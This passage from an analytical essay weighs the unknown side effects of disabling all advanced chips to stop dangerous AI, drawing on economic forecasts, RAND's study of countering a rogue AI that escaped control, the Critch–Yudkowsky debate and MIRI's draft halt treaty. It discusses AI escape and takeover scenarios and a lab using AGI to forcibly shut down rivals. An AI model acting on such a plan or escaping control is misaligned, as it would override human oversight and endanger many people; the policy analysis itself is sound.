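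Rhodium Group did not estimate the fall in GDP. The GDP loss from these items could be smaller than 2.4 trillion, because revenue figures count suppliers' work more than once. But the analysts left out sanctions, fighting and all second-order effects. They thought the second-order effects alone, such as those involving spare parts for medical devices and telephone networks, would probably add trillions, but they called the full impact of such a chip shortage "incalculable".

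Bloomberg Economics (2026) did estimate a fall in GDP, and its headline figure is for a war between the United States and China, not a blockade. Its first estimate, which appeared in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* in January 2024, was about 10 trillion dollars. The update of February 2026 put the loss at 10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP, in the first year. The economists calculated it roughly as follows:

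1. They estimated how many chips would be missing. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 per cent of its supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of its supply of simpler ones. In a war, China would also stop exporting chips, and shipping problems would disrupt factories elsewhere.
2. They assumed that factories which build chips into their products would cut output in line with their chip supply. Outside China, a war would reduce output of advanced electronics by 75 per cent, and output of cars, home electronics and other chip-using goods by 65 per cent.
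3. They used tables of what industries buy from one another to estimate the effect on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers.
4. They added the effects of lost trade. The United States and China would stop trading altogether, and ports in East Asia would handle less cargo. If an industry lost both chips and trade, they counted only the larger loss.
5. They added a financial shock on the scale of the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

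Step 2 in effect assumes that the elasticity of substitution between chips and everything else is zero, so nothing can replace missing chips. Supply-chain specialists call a part like this a "golden screw", because production stops without it.

Bloomberg Economics expected a blockade, the event that Rhodium Group studied, to reduce world GDP by 5.3 per cent, or about 5.9 trillion dollars. Part of that loss comes from effects that Rhodium deliberately left out. The industries that use chips directly also happen to make up 5.3 per cent of world output. None of them loses more than 60 per cent of its production in the blockade scenario, so the direct loss is at most 3.2 per cent of world GDP. The remaining loss, at least two percentage points, comes from suppliers, tariffs and financial markets.

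The 2024 and 2026 editions of the estimate agree closely. For a blockade, the first gave losses of 5 per cent for the world, 3.3 for the United States and 8.9 for China, and the second gave 5.3, 3.2 and 8.9. Their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, since the same organisation produced both using similar assumptions. In 2024 the economists warned that those assumptions largely drove the results. They also assumed a war would last a year, though in 2026 they thought a few months plausible, and they left out Chinese minerals and any use of nuclear weapons. In their most extreme case, where all chip-dependent production stopped during a war, world GDP would fall by more than 15 per cent.

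Experts also disagree about what would happen first. Bloomberg Economics expected factories to use up their stocks of chips within weeks of a blockade. *Scared Strait*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, predicts that financial markets would react first and that damage to the real economy would take longer to emerge.

The blockade estimate is probably the closest thing to a published forecast of what would happen if production of advanced chips ended. The match is imperfect because a blockade would also cut off supplies of simple chips and would leave more than a third of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity running.

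Like the shortage of 2021, it is a much poorer guide to the loss of chips already in use, because the economists modelled direct cuts only to industries that build chips into products. If installed chips failed as well, most of the other 95 per cent of the economy would suffer directly, and there seems to be no published model of that.

### The claim that most Americans would die

One forecast is that nine out of ten Americans would die within a year of an EMP attack. In July 2008, the physicist William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study the threat, testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel he had read before publication, *One Second After*, in which 90 per cent of the population is dead a year after such an attack. He asked whether this was realistic.

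According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Graham replied that the figure was "in the correct range". He acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. But most Americans do not produce their own food, and the population was far smaller when people did. Graham thought 30 million people, or ten per cent of the population, was probably about as many as could survive in "a basically rural economy".

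Other witnesses later stated the figure with less hesitation. Pry (2014), who was urging Congress to pass a law to protect the grid, told a House subcommittee that an EMP could kill nine in ten Americans "through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". In July 2015 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, gave a Senate committee two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds of the population and 90 per cent. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, he credited both to the commission's 2008 report.

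Defenders of the 90 per cent figure deny that it comes from the novel. But The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a passage from the 2008 report that says only that "many people may ultimately die". The National Interest also quotes a commission member, Lowell Wood, as saying that the commission expected tens of millions of deaths if the power stayed off for over a year, and "perhaps a great deal more". Neither statement includes a calculation that leads to 90 per cent, and the only recorded reasoning for it seems to be Graham's comparison with a rural past.

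The result of such a comparison depends on the year chosen. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, which fits Graham's figure. In 2017 the commission noted that the country had fewer than 60 million people in the 1800s, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. If 60 million of 300 million survived, 80 per cent would die. The population was 106 million in 1920, when most American homes still had no electricity, and using that figure implies that about 65 per cent would die.

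The population in any of these years does not set a limit on how many people could survive. The country's farms in 1860, for example, might have been able to feed more people than lived there. The comparison also leaves out help from abroad and any repairs during the year. But people in 1860 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, as the commission pointed out in 2017, so a modern population might cope worse without power than its ancestors did.

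Johns Hopkins APL (2022), a university laboratory, describes the commissioners as experts in the physics of EMP and in energy, telecommunications and defence. That background is good for predicting which equipment would fail, but less useful for predicting what hungry people would do in the third month. When Bartlett asked why political leaders took so little interest in the threat, Graham said a sociologist might answer better than an engineer and physicist. A sociologist might also be better at estimating the death toll.

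In April 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, published a much milder forecast after three years of work. EPRI (2019) had tested grid equipment in laboratories to find out how strong a surge would break it. Its researchers compared the results with a computer model of the surges that the equipment would experience. They concentrated on relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* gives the main findings:

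- A moderately strong pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 per cent of the digital relays at the ends of transmission lines, and a more severe one about 15 per cent.
- Several states could lose power together.
- The researchers did not expect widespread immediate damage to large transformers, which are slow to replace.
- They found no support for the belief that the whole country could be without power for years.

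The study covered only the long-distance transmission system, not power stations, local lines or customers' equipment. The researchers were unsure how the grid would behave with many damaged relays. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* adds that they expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts only if companies had already installed protection against the first part of the pulse. Critics thought the study's assumptions were too mild, and OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) set out objections after a meeting of nearly 200 specialists. Electricity companies had an interest in the result because they might have had to pay for the protection.

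Solar storms, which affect power grids much as the slowest part of an EMP does, show how hard the damage is to predict. In 1989, a storm brought down Quebec's whole grid in 93 seconds. About 6 million customers lost power for about ten hours, but very little equipment was damaged. In 2003, South Africa's grid stayed up through a storm that was only a fifth as strong, by an American regulator's figures. But that storm went on for days, and the country lost 12 transformers over the following months.

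Graham estimated how many people would die if the whole country lost its infrastructure for a year, while EPRI's researchers studied whether the grid would fail for that long. EPRI's findings make such a long blackout seem less likely, but they aren't evidence about how many people would die in one.

The failure of the chips is a premise of the thought experiment, so the death toll is what matters, and nobody has estimated it well.

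### RAND on the harm from extreme measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, PE-A4361-1, November 2025) came closer to the thought experiment. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, considered a few extreme responses to an AI that had escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. He called the analysis preliminary and did not quantify the side effects.

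He expected an attack on electronics to cause "massive collateral damage", above all to electricity supplies. He also judged its effects "likely unknowable" without trying it. That judgement concerns the first-order effect, which is the set of machines that would fail. The second-order effects depend on which machines fail, so a forecaster would have to predict them without that information. The original thought experiment avoids this difficulty by supposing that every GPU stops.

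Vermeer thought that a global loss of internet communications would also cause massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being, unless people had prepared for it. The amount of harm would depend on which services stopped and for how long. The inventories of chip use leave out both facts.

Vermeer added that before using any such measure, decision-makers would need to be sure "that the cure was not worse than the disease". The measure would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep resisting the AI. If the AI survived, people would have crippled the computers, telephones and power supplies they needed to continue the fight. Vermeer thought it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using an attack on electronics could be met, though he did not claim to have shown that the cure would be worse. He concluded that governments should concentrate on prevention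 and on joint planning before a crisis.

### The Year 2000 bug

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so "99" meant 1999. A program that read "00" as 1900 might treat a pensioner as not yet born or a new bank card as long expired. By the late 1990s, many people feared that such errors would stop power stations, banks and air traffic all at once. The research company Gartner estimated that repairs would cost 300 to 600 billion dollars worldwide. Edward Yardeni, a prominent economist at Deutsche Bank's American investment arm, put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent.

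Almost everything kept working on 1 January 2000, but there were some failures. In Britain, thousands of shop terminals had stopped accepting cards a few days earlier, because their software looked ahead to dates in the new year. The United States temporarily lost some of its spy satellite images. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody traced the error until May. This kind of second-order effect is the hardest to foresee, because the computer kept running and its answers looked normal.

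People still argue about why so little went wrong. Many of the engineers who did the repairs believe the repairs worked. The US Department of Commerce estimated that the United States alone had spent about $100 billion on the repairs. Programmers had found and corrected many real errors when they tested systems with the clock set forward. A special committee of the US Senate subtitled its final report *Crisis Averted*.

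Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin replied that people who had done very little were fine too. Italy and Russia had spent far less than the United States. The American government was so worried about Russia and three neighbouring countries that it let non-essential embassy staff leave them before the date. Many small businesses and schools had also decided to wait and fix whatever broke. If the bug had been as dangerous as people had warned, some of these countries and organisations should have had serious trouble.

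Defenders of the repairs reasonably point out that late starters often used software that American suppliers had already corrected, and that many of them depended less on computers. But that cannot explain why programs written for one local bank or ministry caused so little trouble. Most likely, repairs prevented many failures like the one in Sheffield, and the most pessimistic forecasters overestimated how far such failures would spread. Those forecasters had also worried about simple chips in lifts, pipelines and power stations, but most of these turned out not to depend on the year.

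The forecasts can't be scored fairly, because people acted on them. This is Merton's self-defeating prediction on a very large scale. The recession Yardeni predicted did not come, and his warning and others like it may have helped prevent it.

Preparation was also unusually easy. Everyone knew the exact date years ahead, and an engineer could see what the bug would do to a machine by changing its clock. Programmers could repair one system at a time, using working computers.

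### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021, Russia supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether their country could afford to stop buying it. *What If?*, published that March by the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues, estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent. The paper compared this with the 4.5 per cent fall in the first year of the pandemic. One of the nine was David Baqaee, whose work with Farhi on hard-to-replace inputs provided part of the method.

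Bachmann and colleagues assumed that other suppliers and fuels would make up for some of the loss, leaving Germany with about 30 per cent less gas. The dispute was mainly about how easily people could manage with less. In the formula from the earlier worked example, where an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs, losing 30 per cent of it lowers output by 0.4 per cent at an elasticity of 1, by 2.3 per cent at 0.1, and by 30 per cent at zero. Nobody could measure the elasticity beforehand, so an economist would expect a recession if they believed gas users had even a little flexibility, and a collapse if they believed users had none.

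Many people in industry and government believed they had almost none. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that a sudden stop could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work. Some economists also expected larger losses. Germany's central bank thought GDP could be up to 5 per cent lower, and Tom Krebs of the University of Mannheim thought a loss of up to 12 per cent was possible.

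Germany did not impose the ban, but Russia cut deliveries from June 2022 and closed the main pipeline around the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Moll, Schularick and Zachmann looked back at the argument and found that Germany had replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries and had cut its consumption by about 20 per cent. Industry used 26 per cent less gas and households 17 per cent less. Energy-intensive factories reduced their output sharply, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly. The country had a mild recession that winter, and then the economy stagnated.

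Some companies adapted without replacing gas. Chemical companies make ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser, from natural gas. When gas became too expensive, some of them shut down their ammonia plants and bought ammonia from abroad. An engineer who correctly found that the plants could not run on anything else would have been wrong to infer from this how the economy would fare.

Bachmann and colleagues appear to have been clearly right, but the test was not quite the one they had proposed. They had considered an immediate stop in the spring, whereas the actual cut-off came in stages and left most of the summer to fill gas stores. The winter was also mild, and the government promised up to 200 billion euros in support. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were partly assessing their own work.

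German gas stores were still more than 60 per cent full at the end of the winter, which suggests that the country had some margin for an earlier stop or colder weather. Krebs and the economist Isabella Weber nevertheless argued later that Germany had lost about as much output in the energy crisis as in the financial crisis or the pandemic. The apparent size of the loss depends partly on whether one compares output with its level before the crisis or with the level it would otherwise have reached.

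A forecast of German GDP also left out the effects on people in other countries. European buyers paid so much for liquefied gas that Pakistan and Bangladesh could not get all they needed, and both had long power cuts. Substitution worked for Germany partly because richer buyers could outbid poorer ones.

### Which conditions a loss of chips would lack

Bachmann and colleagues had three advantages. They knew what would be missing, because gas is a single substance and meters record how much of it each large user takes. Users had months of warning in which to fill storage and find other suppliers. And prices still led users to economize, as in Hayek's tin example. Forecasters of the Year 2000 bug had the first two advantages to an even greater degree, but most of them underestimated what people would do with the time.

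| Condition | Year 2000 bug | German gas | Sudden loss of all advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known input | Yes, dates in software | Yes, metered gas | Only partly |
| Warning | Years | Months | None |
| Working prices | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Help from places not affected | Corrected software from suppliers | Gas from other countries | Little beyond older machines |

The four versions of the thought experiment differ widely in how far they meet the conditions in the table. If only accelerators failed, the price system would still work and forecasters could estimate the loss from sales figures, though users would have no warning. If only production ended, existing chips would act as a reserve, like full gas storage, and give their owners several years to adapt. An agreed shutdown could meet every condition, while the loss of all advanced chips would meet almost none.

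Experts have erred in both directions. Their predictions of how long a repair or a shortage will last have often been too optimistic, as they were after the South Korean fire and during the car-chip shortage. Those who predicted the collapse of a whole economy in 2000 or 2022 were too pessimistic. One possible reason is that experts predicting repairs and shortages overlooked obstacles to their own plans, while those predicting collapse didn't account for the plans that millions of other people would make.

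That pattern comes from only a few cases, and it may not hold for a loss of all advanced chips. The pessimists of 2000 and 2022 were wrong largely because people found substitutes, using computers, telephones and banks that still worked. An economist who lowered every alarming forecast to allow for human ingenuity would have done well in both years. After a loss of chips, the same adjustment could be far too large for the first weeks, even if it proved right a few years later.

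## Does not knowing the side effects count against acting?

Nobody can reliably estimate the harm that would follow if the world lost its advanced chips. Critics of the pivotal act see this as a strong reason to leave the chips alone. Supporters reply that nobody can foresee what AI will do if the chips keep running either, and that it could kill everyone. A better forecast of the side effects would not resolve the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about how likely extinction is and who has the right to decide.

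### Harm from the intention alone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the damage starts long before any hardware is disabled. Suppose a laboratory plans to build AGI and use it to shut down every rival by force. It has to hire people who can tolerate being the rest of the world's adversary, and other institutions stop wanting to work with it. As the staff grows, colleagues know one another less well, and someone who questions the plan begins to look like a possible traitor. If the laboratory gets its powerful system, people who have waited years to make a difference with it will find it hard to stop and check. Employees who leave tell other companies about the plan. Those companies then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they hurry and take more risks.

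The laboratory causes this harm even if it never acts, and even if acting would not have affected hospitals or banks. But Critch is predicting how people would behave rather than describing an actual case, so the size of the harm is also a guess.

He also finds a gap in the supporters' reasoning. He agrees that AGI is dangerous, and that if the world lets careless projects continue, one of them will probably cause extinction. It does not follow that the first careful group has to stop the others itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it could show to influential people who had not believed such things were possible. They could then help to bring in regulation. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch recommends many acts by many people and institutions instead of one. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but expects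 less extreme risk-taking. (He does want humanity to have some emergency means of stopping hardware that runs an AI out of control. He just doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning it.)

Critics on the forums worried more about side effects. One feared that somebody would take the talk of burning GPUs literally and try it with an AI too weak or too badly aligned to avoid catastrophic collateral damage. Another complained that supporters treat a political problem as a technical one. In this critic's view, a ban on building AGI restricts people's freedom, so either most people agree to it and enforce it on the rest, or a few people force it on everyone. A machine used to force a ban on people is a weapon, however good its owner's reasons, and people don't like being threatened with weapons.

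That complaint is partly about fairness, but it also bears on prediction. If two hostile nuclear powers lost their computers in the same hour and neither knew who did it, their generals' conclusions in the next hour could matter more than everything that happened in the hospitals. An inventory of chips would not help anyone predict those conclusions.

### Yudkowsky's replies

One of Critch's gentler examples was a far more secure internet, with a built-in system to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run this system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused to take part. He explained that his own example, "burn all GPUs", was meant "to be frank about these things being scary". A plan can sound harmless only because its details are missing, and nobody can tell whether it is less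 frightening than Yudkowsky's until someone fills them in.

This is a good answer to a vague alternative. But Yudkowsky was frank only about the force involved. He never described what would happen to people who depend on the chips, and harm to them also counts against acting.

One of his defenders distinguished two meanings of "safe". It can mean that an action is unlikely to cause a disaster, or that a disaster is unlikely to follow it. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, if a laboratory declines to act and extinction follows, the laboratory did not cause it, but everyone still dies. On this view, it is a mistake to count only the harm that one's own action causes.

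Supporters also say that extinction is so much worse than economic ruin that the comparison is easy. One commenter wrote that if burnt GPUs were the only loss to most people, the problem would be negligible for the species. Most critics could agree with this, since they dispute only the premise that the losses would stop at burnt GPUs.

Ignorance about the future of AI gives supporters a better argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, notes that researchers have no reliable way to predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Progress can also jump. One new design for AI models, the transformer, cut the computation needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. So anyone who objects to acting because the consequences are unknown has to explain why the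 unknown consequences of carrying on are more acceptable.

Critics reply that AI companies release one model after another, so people can watch each one and change course, while the sudden loss of all advanced chips would not give them that chance. This argument works only if some warning comes before the fatal model, and supporters doubt that it will.

### A break-even calculation

The comparison is easier to follow with numbers, all of them invented. Let $b$ be the amount by which acting lowers the chance of extinction, $p$ the chance that acting causes civilisation to collapse, and $c$ how bad a collapse is if extinction counts as 1. Acting is worthwhile if

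$$b > p\,c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p < \frac{b}{c}.$$

If acting cuts the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points and a collapse is half as bad as extinction, the expected benefit and harm are equal when the probability $p$ that acting causes a collapse is $0.1/0.5$, or 20 per cent.

Now suppose the best experts can say only that the chance of collapse is between 1 and 50 per cent. Acting is as good as a 9.5-point cut in the chance of extinction if the chance of collapse is 1 per cent, but as bad as a 15-point rise if it is 50 per cent.

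Taking an average doesn't help much, because two forecasters with the same range and no further evidence can weight it differently and reach opposite conclusions. If one treats every value from 1 to 50 per cent as equally likely, the average is 25.5 per cent, and acting is a mistake. The other, who doesn't even know the rough size of the risk, might give every doubling the same weight, so that the risk is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 per cent as between 25 and 50. The average is then 12.5 per cent, and acting is right.

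The break-even point also moves with the other two numbers:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Collapse half as bad as extinction | Collapse a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 100% |
| 3 points | 6% | 30% |
| 1 point | 2% | 10% |

How bad a collapse is depends partly on whom one counts. For someone who counts only people alive today, a collapse that kills half of them is about half as bad as extinction. Someone who also counts future generations may consider it a tenth as bad or much less, provided the survivors recover, because extinction also prevents every later life. If a collapse is less than a tenth as bad as extinction, and acting cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, then acting is worthwhile even if collapse is certain. The side effects then no longer affect the decision, which many people would take as a reason to doubt the method.

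The 10-point cut is a generous assumption for most people who worry about AI. According to MIRI's draft treaty, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. For them, a 10-point cut would mean that acting removed the danger entirely. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone by default. If he thought acting would cut the chance by 60 points, the break-even chance of collapse would be 120 per cent, so he would act whatever the forecast. Two people could therefore agree about the side effects and still reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about how much acting would reduce the risk from AI.

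Critch's argument also lowers the benefit of acting. If the intention to act makes rivals hurry, and this adds 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction, acting reduces that chance by 8 points instead of 10, and the break-even chance of collapse falls from 20 to 16 per cent.

MIRI argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is a reasonable argument for doing something about AI, but anyone who applies the same standard to the remedy would have to reject an act with a 1 per cent chance of causing collapse.

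### If people rebuild the chips

All of these figures hold only if the danger does not come back. If only accelerators failed, factories could deliver new ones within months, and the act would delay the danger only briefly. A delay saves people only if they use it, for instance to learn how to align AI or to agree on a ban. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that they do so in time, and that otherwise the danger returns in full. The 10-point cut then shrinks to 3 points, and the break-even chance of collapse falls to 6 per cent.

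A longer delay would give people a better chance. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that without existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the hardware for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task. But a loss that large would also do the most damage to everyone else, so a planner can't expect such a long delay with only the mild side effects of a small loss.

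The danger could also return before the hardware is replaced. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued for ten years, a developer would need about 1/59,000 of the original computation ($3^{10} = 59{,}049$). The trend would very likely slow, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on chips. Even so, a ten-year gap in chip supply would probably delay dangerous AI by less than ten years, unless governments also restricted research.

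### Decisions that can't be undone

When a decision can't be reversed, it may be worth waiting to learn more before making it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of collapse is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent, each equally likely, and that a year of study would show which. Acting at once would raise the chance of extinction by an average of 2.75 percentage points. Never acting would leave it unchanged. A group that waits and then acts only if the answer is 1 per cent would cut it by 9.5 points half the time, or 4.75 on average. If the year's delay loses 2 of the 10 points that acting would have saved, waiting still cuts the chance of extinction by 3.75 points on average, which is better than either alternative.

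The calculation holds only if study can find the answer and the group can still act afterwards. A secret group can't run a trial or question the people affected, so the year of study might not narrow the range. Yudkowsky also doubted that there would be much time, since he expected others to have AGI soon after the first groups did.

Supporters can also argue from irreversibility, because survivors of a collapse may rebuild but extinction is permanent. If the only choice is between destroying the chips and letting AI development continue, both options may have permanent consequences. By contrast, governments could lift a halt that left the chips intact if the side effects proved intolerable, or extend it if the danger proved real.

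MIRI has worked mainly on this kind of halt in recent years. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work if they later decide to. They rate this path as less risky than a national race to superintelligence, light regulation, or a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. The ratings are their own judgements, and they count slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy.

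Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, add that a halt should preserve AI's benefits and be reversible once AI is safe. One plan they describe would stop only the production of new AI chips. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments adopted it soon enough. Most side effects would appear gradually, as chips wore out, so governments could change course if the first ones were worse than expected.

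### A halt that keeps existing services

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out MIRI's most detailed version of a halt. Its central rules, besides the limits on training new models, are these:

- Companies may keep running the AI models they already have, but may not retrain them with more than $10^{23}$ operations.
- Anyone with a group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, must keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The owner keeps the chips and can use them remotely.
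- If inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

The drafters considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries more time to react if someone broke the rules. Although they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they did not think the extra time was "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips", because they believed inspectors could keep track of the hardware.

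A government that followed this plan would need to know much less about side effects than a group that destroyed chips. On the first day, a hospital's AI tools would still work and its patient records would be untouched. Patients would mainly lose products that nobody has built yet. That loss could be very large over twenty years if it included a cure for a common cancer, but nobody's current treatment depends on those products.

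The treaty's drafters accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but give no estimate. Owners could still rent out existing chips, so lenders would lose less than if the chips were destroyed. But investors have already paid for future growth, so share prices might still fall sharply, as in the Bank of England's scenario of lost confidence in AI profits.

The promise to leave current services alone also depends on when the treaty starts, because it works only while the models already in use are safe to run. In August 2025, the drafters thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have become more capable since. If some of them could now do dangerous research, inspectors would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development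 of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity. The longer governments wait, the more existing services a halt would disrupt and the more its planners would need to know about them.

### Who decides on the exemptions

Under the treaty, an international office called the Coalition Technical Body would write the exemptions. It could allow larger training runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it would keep a list of approved training methods. At first sight this avoids the knowledge problem, because the officials have to judge whether an activity could lead towards superintelligence, not how every clinic would manage without it. AI experts may be able to make that judgment from an office.

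But the rules would also affect people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of hardware that owners must declare, which would include the machines that run weather forecasts. Officials could also limit how fast the chips in a facility exchange data, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A weather model that divides the atmosphere among hundreds of chips needs fast connections too, because the air in each chip's region affects the air in the regions next to it. An official who understood AI but not weather forecasting might set a limit that made flood warnings for Alpine valleys late or useless.

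Countries that stayed out of the treaty could lose more. Members would need the office's approval to sell them any advanced chip, even one unsuited to AI. The draft defines "advanced" as made with a process of 28 nanometres or better, which covers ordinary server and phone processors and even some microcontrollers. A pump manufacturer in such a country might have to wait for permission to buy a part that costs a few dollars.

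So the exemptions move part of the knowledge problem to whoever writes the list, but they also make mistakes much easier to correct, because the chips still exist. If the limit ruins weather forecasts, the weather service can complain and an official can change the limit. At worst, people go without good forecasts until the complaint is resolved.

That makes the speed of the complaints process important, and the draft is uneven on this point. The head of the office can change key limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. A hospital or weather service that needs a limit relaxed has no equally quick procedure. The office can grant an exemption, but the United States or China can veto it. The draft does let people on the spot decide in one case, since an owner who has to move chips in an emergency may do so first and report it afterwards.

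The owners who complain most effectively may not be the ones who most need their machines. A large cloud company can send lawyers to explain why its machines are vital, while a rural clinic may not know which machines it depends on. The office would probably learn of the clinic's problem only after something had stopped working. If the halt is reversible, the office could then restore the service, though perhaps too late to help some patients.

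MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members would hold a conference every three years to review the treaty. The conference might suit broad questions, such as whether the training limit is too low. The drafters describe many of their numbers as guesses. A patient who needs a scan can't wait three years, so the office would have to handle ordinary mistakes.

### What notice costs

Owners would have 120 days to register their larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. That would give a hospital time to find out which of its suppliers had machines on the list, but it would also give a company time to hide chips. The drafters discuss a gentler, staged timetable. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under control within the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could learn from the first sites before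 they reached the small ones, where local circumstances vary most. But the drafters warn that stages might give governments more opportunity to set up secret data centres.

They expect inspectors to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations. At the same rate, 100 would reach it in about four months but would need more than three years to reach $10^{25}$, a level that about 30 models had passed by 2025. A few small hidden sites would therefore be tolerable at first. They would become more dangerous each year if training methods kept improving, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

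The bigger drawback of giving notice may be the time before the 120 days start. Governments would have to negotiate first, and MIRI expects them to work up to a treaty in stages, from joint promises and limited information-sharing to tests of inspection methods. Barnett and colleagues found that most halt plans rely on technology that has no working prototype. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years could reasonably doubt that all this would be ready, while someone who expects it in fifteen would lose little by starting with the gentlest stage. The choice between a careful halt and a drastic act therefore depends heavily on how soon each person expects the danger.

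The treaty would be only partly reversible. A country that found the side effects unbearable could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but during that year the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Its hospitals and weather service might then lose accelerators they had been allowed to use while the country was a member.

Members could also use force as a last resort against a country or group that seemed to be building superintelligence and would not stop. They would have to minimize harm to others and stop once the project ended. This aim is far narrower than disabling the world's chips and leaves out most of the machines people depend on. But the drafters' belief that a data centre can probably be shut down "without much collateral damage" looks optimistic after the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which disrupted banks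 and delivery services across the region.

Under the treaty, governments should avoid housing AI chips in the same facilities as ordinary computers, because mixed sites are harder to inspect. Following this rule would also make an attack on an AI site less likely to disrupt a bank. However, the drafters add that this separation is not strictly necessary and might be more trouble than it is worth.
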